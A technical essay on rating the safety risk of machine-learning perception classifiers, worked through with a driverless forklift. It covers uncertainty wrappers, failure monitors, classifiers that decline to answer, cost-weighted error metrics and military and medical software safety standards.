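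Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, tested a wrapper on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. They varied the weather and placed pedestrians up to 25 metres away. They used about 1.2 million cases to build the tree, 402,040 to calculate the bounds at 99.99% confidence, and 400,884 to evaluate them. The weather in the last two sets was based on ten years of German records.

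The wrapper's score was the average squared difference between its error estimate and the outcome, counting an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0. The score was 0.122, and underestimated error rates contributed less than one millionth to it. So among images given the same estimate, that estimate was almost never below the actual error rate. The estimates were also informative, but they accounted for only about 40% of the variation between right and wrong answers. The rest was variation among images with the same estimate.

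The tree's estimates can jump when a pedestrian's distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother methods. The best one improved the total score slightly, to 0.119, but underestimating errors now contributed 0.059 to that score. The tree therefore seems preferable for a safety rating, despite its jumps.

The real confidence is probably lower than 99.99%, because the data came from simulated sequences and neighbouring images of one pedestrian are not independent. Such high confidence also requires many cases in every group. Even if no errors occur, establishing a 4% bound at 99.99% confidence requires 226 independent cases, and establishing the forklift's limit of 0.08% would require about 11,500. A tree with ten groups would require ten times as many, and more if some groups are rare.

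Data can run out quickly when results are split by condition. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) sorted a detector's results on real street images by weather and time of day. The detector found 65% of the people overall and 65% in clear daylight, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The paper's method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to that count, which gives an estimate of 25%. This weakness doesn't show in the overall figure, but 22 cases are too few to measure it well.

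They also simulated errors in recognising the situation. When they counted results from clear days as fog at dawn, the estimate for fog at dawn became too optimistic. Even a small share of these errors had a visible effect because there were few genuine cases. A wrapper's estimates therefore depend on the accuracy of its rain sensor or clock as well as on its statistics.

Estimating the chance of error is also harder when a camera takes several images of the same person, because the errors may share a cause. If the wrapper gives each of ten images a 4% chance of error, multiplying these chances implies that all ten will be wrong about once in 10¹⁴ encounters, a rate that is far too low if the same dark coat causes every error. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) avoid this multiplication in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI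 Models*. Their wrapper for traffic-sign recognition adds facts about the whole series to the tree, such as its length and the share of earlier answers that agree with the current one. They report that this improves the uncertainty estimates.

### Monitors for unfamiliar images

A wrapper can only sort images by factors that somebody has listed. Another kind of monitor detects images unlike the training data. One common version stores the network's internal numbers for each training image, compares them with those for the new image, and raises a warning if even the closest match is far away. This method needs no examples of errors and no list of factors.

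A monitor that looks for unfamiliar images can raise false alarms and miss real errors, because the classifier may recognise a person in an unusual costume but miss an ordinary worker half hidden by a shelf. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compares monitors of this kind with the paper's own monitor, which was trained on labelled examples to predict when a detector would miss somebody. This monitor compares the detector's internal numbers with those of a second, general-purpose vision network and warns when the two do not match.

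They trained and tuned it on about 64,000 photographs containing people and tested it on 2,693 others. They set each monitor's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs and kept it unchanged for six unfamiliar kinds of image, including cartoons, paintings and bad weather. The table gives the percentage of people that the detector found in the images each monitor accepted:

| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Bad weather | Average of all six unfamiliar kinds |
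|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 66.1 | 29.1 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| Trained to predict misses | 84.5 | 71.4 | 34.2 |

On ordinary photographs, the distance monitor was barely better than no monitor, while the trained monitor cut the share of missed people from 35.7% to 15.5%. On the unfamiliar images, the trained monitor lost most of its advantage, and the detector still missed almost two-thirds of the people in the images it accepted. Zimmermann and colleagues claim 85% for unfamiliar images as well in their conclusion, but their own results contradict this. They do not report how many images the monitor rejected, so it is unclear how often a vehicle using it would have to slow down.

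### Classifiers that decline to answer

A classifier can also decline to answer when a score such as its confidence is too low, and leave the decision to a person or a safer procedure. Engineers then report its coverage, which is the share of images it answers, and its error rate on those images. Declining more images normally lowers both.

Manufacturers who have labelled data can choose the threshold with a guarantee. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) did this for a classifier of small photographs that was right on 92.92% of 10,000 test images. It fixed the candidate thresholds in advance and used 1,000 other labelled images to calculate an exact binomial bound on the error rate for each. Because it compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, it made each bound stricter, just as a manufacturer must when picking the best of 100 versions. It then chose the threshold that accepted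 the most images while keeping the bound below 5%.

The best score measured how widely the classifier spread its confidence over the classes. Using it, the classifier answered 84.82% of the test images and was wrong on 2.05% of those. By declining about 15% of the images, it avoided about 75% of its errors. Adding a measure of distance from familiar images worsened both figures, to 80.61% and 2.21%. This agrees with Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that distance is a poor guide to errors on familiar data.

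With only 250 labelled images, Gogulapati could not guarantee the 5% target for the scores that used distance. This is partly because, after the correction for 315 combinations, a threshold has to accept at least 171 images without an error. The experiment covers one dataset and one trained network, and the guarantee holds only if later images come from the same distribution.

Declining becomes less effective under shift. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) includes a test of cancer detection on images from a different hospital system, and describes classifiers under shift as "over-confidently wrong", meaning that they keep classifying images they should decline. Even on familiar images, temperature scaling improved calibration but did not solve the underlying problem. It rescales the confidence scores but barely changes their order, which determines which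 images the classifier declines first. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) reports better results under several kinds of shift with a different score, so some of the loss may be avoidable.

### Slowing the forklift when the classifier is unsure

Suppose a driverless forklift, which cannot leave an image for someone to review later, slows down whenever its classifier's confidence is below a threshold. Where to set the threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is. In the test, the forklift would slow down in 200 of the 2,000 encounters, including 3 of the 4 misses. The other miss would be among the 1,800 encounters at full speed.

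With the same scanner and injury figures as before, the estimated probability of a serious injury at full speed is

1/1,800 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter.

The rating falls from "remote" to "improbable". However, with one miss in 1,800, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 0.26%. That gives about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ serious injuries per encounter, which is still "remote". Without slowing, the upper bound on serious injuries was 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter.

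The improvement is plausible. If the forklift had slowed in a random 10% of encounters, it would have caught three or more of the four misses only about 0.4% of the time. But catching three out of four is also compatible with a true catch rate as low as 25%. The evidence is weaker still if the manufacturer chose the threshold after seeing which encounters the classifier had missed. If the miss rate stayed the same, the manufacturer would need about 14,400 full-speed encounters, with eight misses, to demonstrate the lower rating. This would take about 16,000 encounters in all, or nearly eight months of work for one forklift.

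The calculation also assumes that the forklift is less likely to cause a serious injury when it hits someone at low speed. The classifier missed 3 people in the 200 slow encounters, a rate of 1.5%. If one slow contact in ten caused a serious injury, as at full speed, the probability of a serious injury in those encounters would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is "occasional". If only one in 1,000 does, the probability falls to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The manufacturer can test this assumption with a dummy and a force sensor, without knowing anything about the classifier.

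### When the monitor fails on the same images

The main objection to all these methods is that the monitor is often a learned component too, so its error rate is as hard to determine as the classifier's. It may also fail on the same images. Such failures would be dependent, as with the classifier and the scanner, so the monitor could fail when the classifier misses a person far more often than its overall error rate suggests. An image of a worker in a dark coat in front of a dark shelf may produce almost the same internal numbers as an image of an empty aisle. The classifier then reports "no person" with high confidence, and a monitor that relies on those numbers gives no warning. The forklift's fourth miss could be such a case. The experiments under shift support the objection, since both the trained monitor and the option to decline became much less useful on the images where they were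 most needed.

The usual reply is that a monitor can have a simpler task than the classifier and that engineers can test it separately. It only has to recognise conditions in which the classifier often fails, not find the person. It also does not need an extremely low error rate, since catching three-quarters of the classifier's misses would leave only a quarter of them undetected.

This reply is convincing for a rain sensor or a light meter, because it does not use the camera and a technician can test it directly. It is less convincing for a second network that processes the same image. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor relies partly on a differently trained network, but they acknowledge that an attacker might fool both networks and that images far from the second network's training data could make the monitor perform worse.

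Separate testing also has to measure whether the monitor gives a warning when the classifier misses somebody. The monitor's accuracy on ordinary images reveals little about this. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore evaluates the monitor and the perception system together, counts errors without a warning as failures of the pair, and checks whether the gain in safety reduces availability. Such a test needs actual misses. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 75% of them, it has to catch 11 out of 11. At a miss rate of 0.2%, collecting 11 misses takes about 5,500 encounters, and the result may not carry over to another warehouse.

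A simple monitor can be easier to justify even if it catches fewer misses. Suppose a light meter slows the forklift in all 100 night encounters of the test. This catches two of the four misses and leaves two in 1,900 encounters at full speed. The estimated injury probability is 1.05 × 10⁻⁶, just inside the "remote" row, with an upper bound of 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. Both figures are higher than those for the confidence score. But if the forklift moves to the warehouse with 40% night work, the light meter will still detect darkness, and the estimate for full speed will stay the same as long as the daytime miss rate does. Nobody knows how many misses the confidence score would catch there. However, the light meter would make the forklift drive slowly in 40% of its encounters, and it would not protect a worker whom the classifier misses in daylight.

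## How can a risk figure reflect that some errors are worse than others?

Using a light meter to slow the forklift every night sacrifices time to prevent injuries, and so does making the forklift brake more readily. To judge whether this is worthwhile, an engineer has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Accuracy, the most common measure of a classifier, treats the two errors as equally bad.

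### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

Suppose the manufacturer adds 8,000 passes through empty aisles to the forklift's 2,000 encounters with people, and tests two classifiers on all 10,000 cases:

| Classifier | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 96 | 99% |
| B | 50 | 50 | 99% |

A and B each make 100 errors. Under the earlier assumptions about the scanner and the severity of contacts, one miss in 1,000 leads to a serious injury, so B would seriously injure people 12.5 times as often as A.

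To count both kinds of error in one figure, the engineer needs a common unit, such as one needless stop. If the manufacturer considers a serious injury as bad as 99,000 needless stops, the average miss costs 99,000/1,000 = 99 stops. Haimerl and Reich also include the chance that an error leads to harm in the cost of the error. A cost matrix lists the cost of every combination of decision and truth:

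| | Person there | Nobody there |
|---|---|---|
| Forklift brakes | 0 | 1 |
| Forklift drives on | 99 | 0 |

The expected cost is the average of these costs, weighted by how often each combination occurs. Over the whole test, the total is 4 × 99 + 96 = 492 stops for A and 50 × 99 + 50 = 5,000 for B, about ten times as many.

### From costs to a braking threshold

The same costs determine when the forklift should brake. The general rule, as Elkan (2001) states it in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each class for the current input. If *p* is the chance that the image contains a person, braking costs (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm) on average, and driving on costs *p* × C(miss). Braking is cheaper when

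*p* > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

If failing to brake for a person is 99 times as bad as braking for an empty aisle, the threshold is 1/100. The forklift should brake whenever the chance of a person exceeds 1%, even if the aisle is 98% likely to be empty. This requires a calibrated score. If people appear in 3% of the images that the classifier scores at 0.5%, the forklift will drive on when it should brake.

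The threshold also depends on the rest of the machine. If the scanner fails after 30% of misses, as in the example of people lying on the floor, 3 misses in 100 lead to a serious injury. A miss is then as bad as 2,970 stops, and the threshold falls to about 0.03%.

The formula sets the cost of correct answers to zero. In an earlier example, the load slid off and seriously injured somebody once in 200,000 correct stops, which adds about 0.5 to the cost of each correct stop. This barely changes the threshold, but A's 1,996 correct stops would add 988 to its total of 492. Haimerl and Reich also leave out the costs of correct answers and list this among their study's limitations.

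### A risk-based metric for two classes

Medical researchers seldom weight errors by their consequences when they evaluate classifiers. Haimerl and Reich searched a medical database in November 2022 and examined 30 papers from the previous year that tested a two-class classifier for a medical use. Only one, among the three whose classifiers predicted a patient's risk, considered the consequences of errors in its evaluation. The sample covers one year and only papers with free full text, but it is enough to show the usual practice.

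Their own metric starts from the expected cost, which they call expected risk:

expected risk = C(false alarm) × *N* × false-alarm rate + C(miss) × *P* × miss rate,

where *P* and *N* are the numbers of positive and negative cases in real use. Dividing by C(false alarm) × *N* leaves

false-alarm rate + *c* × miss rate, with *c* = (C(miss) × *P*) / (C(false alarm) × *N*).

They call *c* the risk ratio. It combines how bad the two errors are with how often each could occur. A final step turns the result into a score between 0 and 1, the weighted balanced accuracy:

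WBA = 1 − (false-alarm rate + *c* × miss rate) / (1 + *c*).

(The last lines of their printed derivation swap two terms and so put the weight for misses on false alarms. The version here follows from the lines before.)

The forklift's expected risks change a lot when they reflect how often people appear in real use. People appeared in 20% of the test cases, but suppose they appear in only 1% of the aisles the forklift drives through. Then *c* = 99 × 1/99 = 1, and the expected risks are 0.014 for A and 0.031 for B. A is still better, but B's risk is now only a little over twice A's, instead of ten times. On the test data, A was the better choice as long as a miss was worse than one false alarm. In real use, a miss has to be more than about 25 times as bad as a false alarm, because there are many more empty aisles in which A can stop needlessly.

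Haimerl and Reich's best-known result is that ignoring that some errors are worse than others can raise the overall risk by up to 196%. They used invented formulas for the two error rates as functions of the threshold, not a trained classifier. For a given risk ratio *c*, they compared the best threshold for that ratio with 0.5, the best threshold when *c* = 1. The 196% comes from the weakest of their four invented classifiers at *c* = 10. At a threshold of 0.5, its error rates are both about 27%, so its expected risk is about 0.27 + 10 × 0.27, or 2.94 with unrounded rates. The best threshold, 0.04, lowers the risk to 1.00.

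According to the paper's formulas, that best threshold produces a false-alarm rate of about 96%. A test that labelled every patient ill would also have an expected risk of 1.00, so the weak classifier is no better than that at these costs. The strongest of the four classifiers is a more realistic guide. Moving its threshold from 0.5 to 0.38 cuts its miss rate from about 4% to 0.8% and raises its false-alarm rate from 4% to 15%. Its risk would be 98% higher if the threshold stayed at 0.5. When *c* is between 0.5 and 2, the choice of threshold changes the risk by less than 12% for all four.

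### Several classes

A classifier with three classes can make six kinds of error. Wiggerthale, Haimerl and Reich (2026) extend the metric to this case in *Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models*. They define the expected risk as

ER = sum over all true classes *i* and reported classes *j* of *d*ᵢ × *c*ᵢⱼ × *p*ᵢⱼ,

where *d*ᵢ is the share of class *i* in real use, *c*ᵢⱼ is the cost of reporting *j* when the truth is *i*, and *p*ᵢⱼ is how often the classifier does this in the test. The score is

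WBAₙ = (ERₘₐₓ − ER) / ERₘₐₓ,

where ERₘₐₓ is the risk of a classifier that always makes the most expensive error.

They tried it on chest X-rays of healthy people and of patients with pneumonia or tuberculosis. Tuberculosis made up 41% of the test images, but they assumed a share of only 1% in an emergency department. They rated each error on five levels of severity, with a factor of ten between levels:

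| Truth | Share in use | Reported normal | Reported pneumonia | Reported tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | about 90% | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Pneumonia | about 10% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Tuberculosis | about 1% | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |

Multiplying the highest cost in each row by that row's share and adding the results gives ERₘₐₓ = 9 + 10 + 10 = 29. The last column of the next table follows from the scores.

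| Network | Accuracy | WBAₙ | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 72.7% | 0.733 | 7.7 |
| ResNeXt50 | 76.9% | 0.777 | 6.5 |
| ResNet18 | 77.3% | 0.853 | 4.3 |

Ranking the networks by accuracy gives the same order, but ResNeXt50 and ResNet18 have almost the same accuracy, whereas ResNeXt50's expected risk is about 50% higher than ResNet18's. When Wiggerthale and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples from the test images, ResNet18 had the best accuracy in 72% of them and the best WBAₙ in all of them.

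Although their scores look respectable, all three networks do worse than a program that reported pneumonia for every patient, which would have an expected risk of 0.9 + 0 + 1 = 1.9 and a WBAₙ of 0.93. The paper does not mention this, and the score does not show it because it measures the distance from the worst possible classifier, not from the best fixed answer. The forklift's classifier A easily beats both fixed answers. Its risk is 0.014 stops per pass, compared with 0.99 for stopping in every aisle and 0.99 for never stopping for anyone.

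Part of the problem is that the networks report the most probable class, whatever the costs. Wiggerthale and colleagues write that a threshold cannot correct this when there are more than two classes, but Elkan's rule works for any number. Suppose a patient has a 97% chance of being healthy, a 2% chance of pneumonia and a 1% chance of tuberculosis. With the costs above, reporting "normal" costs 12 on average, "tuberculosis" 11.7 and "pneumonia" about 2, so the rule picks "pneumonia". If its probabilities were calibrated, a network that followed this rule would do at least as well on average as one that always gave the same answer. The example also lets a doctor judge the costs, since anyone who would not prescribe antibiotics to this patient disagrees with the cost matrix.

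The X-rays limit what the scores mean. All the pneumonia images came from children aged one to five at one centre in China, while most of the tuberculosis images showed adults. A network could therefore tell the diseases apart partly by the patient's age. Correcting for class frequency does not fix this, because it only reweights the measured error rates.

A normalised score also can't be entered in a risk matrix, because WBAₙ would stay the same even if every error became a thousand times as harmful. Two devices with a score of 0.85 may therefore differ greatly in how much harm they do, although Wiggerthale and colleagues present the normalisation as a way to compare different uses. The score is suitable for choosing between models for one use, but a risk rating needs the expected risk before normalisation.

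### Does ISO 14971 require multiplication?

In their 2026 paper, Wiggerthale and colleagues write that ISO 14971 proposes multiplying likelihood by severity, as these metrics do. This contradicts an earlier paper in which two of the three, Haimerl and Reich, write that the standard leaves open how to combine them. When the 2026 paper first defines risk, it too mentions only a "combination".

The manufacturer therefore has to justify choosing multiplication. It may want to count one death as worse than any number of small injuries that add up to the same total harm, and Haimerl and Reich note that decision theory has other formulas for people who are averse to risk in this way.

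### Weighting an error by what the vehicle must do

For vehicles, engineers can calculate part of the consequence from speed and distance. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) do so in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*. For each object that a car's software misses, they calculate the hardest braking the car would have needed to avoid it. If the object stands still, the braking needed at any moment is

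*v*² / (2 × (*R* − *v* × *t*)),

where *v* is the car's speed, *R* the distance to the object and *t* the reaction time. If the forklift travels at 2 metres per second and reacts in 0.3 seconds, a person 5 metres away requires gentle braking of 0.45 metres per second squared. If the classifier still misses that person at 1 metre, the forklift needs 5 metres per second squared. An ordinary miss rate counts both images equally, but only the second exceeds the limit of 4 at which Kaul and colleagues call a miss critical.

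For a phantom, a nonexistent object that the software reports, they multiply the average needless braking by its duration. In one recording, a phantom stayed in front of the car for 19 seconds. It would never have required more than mild braking, but over the whole period it would have slowed the car by 7.2 metres per second, or 26 kilometres an hour.

They tested three detection systems on two public collections of recorded drives. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their limits for critical errors. These are the results for cars in one of the collections, where each error is one object followed over time:

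| System | Missed cars | Critical misses | Phantom cars | Critical phantoms | Needless braking in total (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 4,816 | 60,242 |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 3,468 | 39,955 |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 454 | 4,723 |

CenterPoint produced 11% more phantoms than AB3DMOT but caused a third less needless braking, because its phantoms were less persistent. Ranking the two by number of errors would have put them in the wrong order for needless braking.

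BEVFusion has by far the fewest phantoms and the most misses, so choosing between it and AB3DMOT still requires deciding how much worse a miss is than a phantom. BEVFusion has 223 more critical misses and 4,362 fewer critical phantoms than AB3DMOT, so AB3DMOT is the better choice if one critical miss is worse than about 20 critical phantoms. If all errors counted, critical or not, the break-even point would be about 54. Kaul and colleagues keep the two kinds of error separate and leave this decision to the reader. They used the same confidence threshold for all three systems, whose scores are not equally calibrated, so a different threshold could change the comparison.

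The method overcounts critical misses because its first check, whether a collision is physically possible, ignores lanes and road edges. About 90% of the critical misses of cars were outside the vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. A stricter check that predicts a single path for each vehicle counted only 2% of all misses as critical, but it may overlook collisions that a later manoeuvre would cause. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their figures to find errors worth a closer look, not to certify that a car is safe.

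Braking effort is also a poor measure of injury, since a missed child and a missed lorry at the same distance and speed get the same figure. *EPSM* (2025) adds a statistical estimate of how severe a collision would be, which distinguishes crashes between vehicles from crashes with people such as pedestrians. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) is simpler and counts only visible objects that significantly affect the vehicle's planned movement. Experiments must test whether such weights predict accidents. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) uses a metric that tests whether the detected outline covers the side of an obstacle facing the car. It checks this metric against the collision rate in simulated driving where the car reacts to what it detects. This is better evidence than a plausible formula, but it depends on how realistic the simulation is.

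### Disputed costs and missing rates

The forklift's cost ratio of 99 depends on equating a broken leg with 99,000 needless stops, and people will disagree about that. The worker suffers the injury, while the company pays for the stops. Haimerl and Reich mention two ways to put health and money on one scale. Both rely on asking people, so the results depend on who is asked. The analyst can ask how much people would pay to reach or keep a certain level of health for a time, or what they would accept in exchange for a micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death.

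Many manufacturers will avoid such questions and convert severity levels into numbers, counting each level as ten times as bad as the one below. But the levels only give an order. The factor of ten is an assumption, and it can lead to absurd results. In the risk matrix used for the forklift, "serious" is two levels above "negligible". If a needless stop is a negligible harm, a serious injury is as bad as 100 needless stops, and a miss is as bad as 100/1,000 = 0.1 stops. The forklift should then drive on until it is 91% sure that somebody is in its way. For a serious injury to be 99,000 times as bad as a needless stop, each level would have to be about 315 times as bad as the one below.

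Disagreement about costs sometimes makes no difference to the decision. Wiggerthale and colleagues multiplied each cost in their X-ray matrix by a random factor. ResNet18 still came first in 97.5% of 1,000 trials when the factors typically raised or lowered a cost 2.7-fold, and in 89.5% when they typically changed it 4.5-fold. In another experiment, they started with equal costs and varied only two. ResNet18 fell from first place to last once reporting pneumonia in a healthy patient was assigned more than about four times the cost of missing pneumonia. An engineer can therefore calculate the ratio at which the decision changes and ask people only whether the true ratio is above or below it, which is easier to agree on than an exact figure.

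The main reply to the objection is that an unweighted metric also contains weights, without stating them. Accuracy counts both errors equally, so the forklift would brake only if the probability that somebody was there exceeded 50%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the correct rates in the two classes, weights a miss relative to a false alarm by the ratio of empty aisles to aisles with a person. A miss therefore counts as much as 99 false alarms if people appear in 1% of aisles, but only 9 if they appear in 10%, although a broken leg is equally bad in both warehouses. As Haimerl and Reich point out, researchers who use a standard metric on balanced data have implicitly assumed that differences in severity and frequency cancel out. This is a convincing argument for stating the weights, but it doesn't show that any particular weights are right.

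Weighting also doesn't help with error rates, which all these formulas need from the place where the classifier is used. It can even make the result less certain, because it puts most of the weight on the rarest events. Four misses account for 80% of classifier A's loss of 492. Its miss rate has a 95% interval of 0.055% to 0.51%, so the loss could be anywhere between about 205 and 1,100 even if the number of false alarms were exact. In the cold store, where nobody has measured the miss rate, the expected loss per encounter is between 0 and 99 stops.

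## What do safety standards use when no probability can be given?

Nobody has measured how often the forklift's classifier misses people in the cold store, so a formula that needs an error rate cannot rate the risk there. Engineers of conventional software have had this problem for decades, because most programs have no failure rate. Their two main options under safety standards are to rate the software by how much control it has over the machine, or to assume that it fails and check whether the rest of the machine still prevents an accident.

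### Rating control instead of probability

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) contains an ordinary risk matrix of severity and probability. For software, however, it says the assessment "cannot rely solely on the risk severity and probability". Determining the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best", and because most software serves one application, engineers cannot estimate its reliability from past records as they do for hardware.

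A classifier is easier to measure than most software, but in the cold store the forklift's manufacturer has no records either.

In place of probability, the standard uses five categories of control. The engineer combines the category with the severity of the possible accident and reads off a number from 1 to 5, the software criticality index:

| Control category | What it means | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
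|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Nothing else can detect the problem and intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Independent safeguards or an operator have time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant | Something else must complete each command, and several independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | The software informs an operator, who need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
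| 5. No safety impact | The software neither controls nor informs anything that matters for safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A catastrophic accident could kill somebody or disable them totally and permanently. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability, and a marginal one could injure somebody enough to keep them off work for at least one day. The standard also sets limits for environmental damage and financial loss.

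The index determines the level of rigour, which is the amount of analysis and testing that the software needs:

- Index 1 requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety testing.
- Index 2 requires the same, except for the analysis of the code.
- Index 3 requires analysis of the requirements and architecture, and in-depth safety testing.
- Index 4 requires only safety testing.
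- Index 5 requires no safety work.

A companion guide, the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), explains how to carry out the work.

If the forklift could kill somebody, the hazard is catastrophic. Without the laser scanner, nothing could intervene when the classifier misses a person, so the classifier's control would be autonomous and its index 1. The scanner makes the control semi-autonomous, but the index stays at 1. To reach index 2, the manufacturer would need redundant control. For example, it could make a separate controller approve every command to drive on and add a second device that can stop the vehicle by itself. Those safeguards would also have to work for people lying on the floor, because the standard requires them for every hazardous condition the engineers have defined.

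If the worst injury were a broken leg that keeps a worker at home for some weeks, the hazard would be marginal and the index would be 3, with or without the scanner. The scanner changes the index only for a critical hazard, from 1 to 2. In the earlier calculations, the same scanner reduced the probability of an injury by a factor of 100.

The two results can differ so much because the index does not measure risk. The Department of Defense states that the criticality table "is not an assessment of risk", although it looks like a risk matrix. An index of 1 means that the software needs a lot of work, not that the design is unacceptable.

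The standard considers risk afterwards. If the developers leave out tasks that index 1 requires, they must record the software's contribution to the system's risk as "high". For indices 2, 3 and 4, they record it as "serious", "medium" and "low" respectively. The programme manager must then either pay for the missing tasks or prepare a formal acceptance of that risk.

If the developers complete the tasks and find a defect, an optional appendix suggests rating it by the number of independent safeguards that remain. For a defect that could contribute to a catastrophic or critical accident, the risk is high with no safeguard left, serious with one, medium with two and low with three. If the forklift's misses count as such a defect, the risk is serious, because only the scanner remains. It is high for a person lying below the scanner's beam, where no safeguard remains. This method gives a usable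 rating without any probability, but the rating is coarse, because a scanner that fails once in ten encounters counts as much as one that fails once in 50,000.

### Code analysis of a trained network

The tasks for index 1 were written for programs that people write line by line. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) studied for the US Navy what happens when these tasks must be applied to a network, in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*. Their invented system has two walking robots that carry hazardous packages to one recipient. An image-recognition network guides each robot on the last stretch. If the network mistakes a stranger for the recipient, the result is a catastrophic accident.

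Index 1 calls for code-level analysis such as modified condition/decision coverage, in which testers show that each condition in a program's decisions can alone change the outcome. This is informative for an instruction such as "brake if a person is ahead and the speed is above 1 metre per second". A neural network's code consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and the network's behaviour depends on the weights that training produced. Testers could check every line without learning whether the network recognises a person in a dark coat. Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that developers probably could not complete the index 1 tasks for a learned function with a catastrophic hazard. Testing every possible input instead would take too long even for a small system.

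Until better methods exist, they advise reducing either the severity of the possible accident or the learned function's autonomy, so that safety depends less on the function. For a catastrophic hazard, the goal should be redundant control, which gives index 2. They admit this is harder for learned functions, which are often the only part of a system that examines the data and decides what to do.

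Index 2 solves only part of the problem, though. It still requires analysis of the architecture and design, and Nagy and Sivapragasam leave open what it means to analyse the architecture, design or code of a network that even its developers understand poorly. A better reason to follow their advice is that a second safeguard makes an accident less likely whatever the index is.

Later military proposals try to adapt the tasks themselves. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes fourteen tasks that Nagy developed for the Navy. They cover five stages, from requirements to testing, and each task gives developers questions for judging the safety and reliability of a learned function. How many tasks apply depends on how much confidence the developers need.

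For the US Army, Mutuel, in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, proposes adapting the criteria for severity, control and rigour, and the way engineers assess defects. She also recommends system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, which looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. A team first names the losses it wants to prevent. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process, identifies the commands that could be unsafe, and works out how each could come about. A command can be unsafe in four ways, which for the forklift's brakes would be:

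- The forklift does not brake for a person.
- It brakes when braking is dangerous, and its load slides off.
- It brakes too late.
- It stops braking too soon, because the classifier has lost sight of the person.

The second case can happen even when the classifier is right. STPA produces requirements and test cases without using any probability, so it cannot show how often the forklift brakes too late. Mutuel describes such analyses as a way forward but not a complete solution.

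None of this appears to have led to a new edition of the standard. According to Green, the Air Force drafted one, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021, with a cover letter that called the existing guidance on machine learning "woefully lacking". The draft's criticality index for artificial intelligence was still unfinished. In October 2024, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported from the Pentagon, in *MIL-STD-882E*, that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the current edition. A new edition still needed a recommendation from the responsible working group and approval from the Defense Standardization Council. The Pentagon had issued an amendment in September 2023, but it concerned harm to civilians. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated 1 May 2026, still refers to MIL-STD-882E.

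### Assuming that the software fails

IEC 62304, the international standard for developing and maintaining medical software, instead sorts software into classes by the harm it could contribute to. When choosing a class, the manufacturer must assume that the software fails with probability 1. Class C software could contribute to a death or serious injury, class B software could contribute to a lesser injury, and class A software creates no unacceptable risk. Since a 2015 amendment, the manufacturer may consider safeguards outside the software before choosing the class.

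The ISO guidance that accompanies ISO 14971 is less strict. When nobody can estimate a probability, it allows a reasonable worst-case estimate, for which 1 is a convenient default. *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)* (Smith, 2018) quotes an American military handbook that similarly sets the probability of software errors in fault trees to 1 "where no supporting analysis or assurance rationale is provided".

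If the forklift's classifier always missed people, the probability of a serious injury would be

1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³ per encounter,

which is "frequent" in the matrix used so far. For a serious injury, the entry is "reduce". (In the Department of Defense's example bands, the same number is only "occasional".) At 25,000 encounters a year, this would mean 25 serious injuries per forklift. Nobody expects that many, of course. The figure shows how much the design relies on the classifier.

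To return to the original 2 × 10⁻⁶ without relying on the classifier, the manufacturer would need a scanner that fails no more than once in 50,000 encounters. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes 150,000 encounters without a failure. The matrix entry already changes to "accept" when the scanner fails less than once in 10,000 encounters, and 30,000 encounters without a failure would be about enough to show that. The manufacturer could also keep its scanner and add a second device that fails once in 500 encounters. If the two failed independently, they would fail together once in 50,000 encounters.

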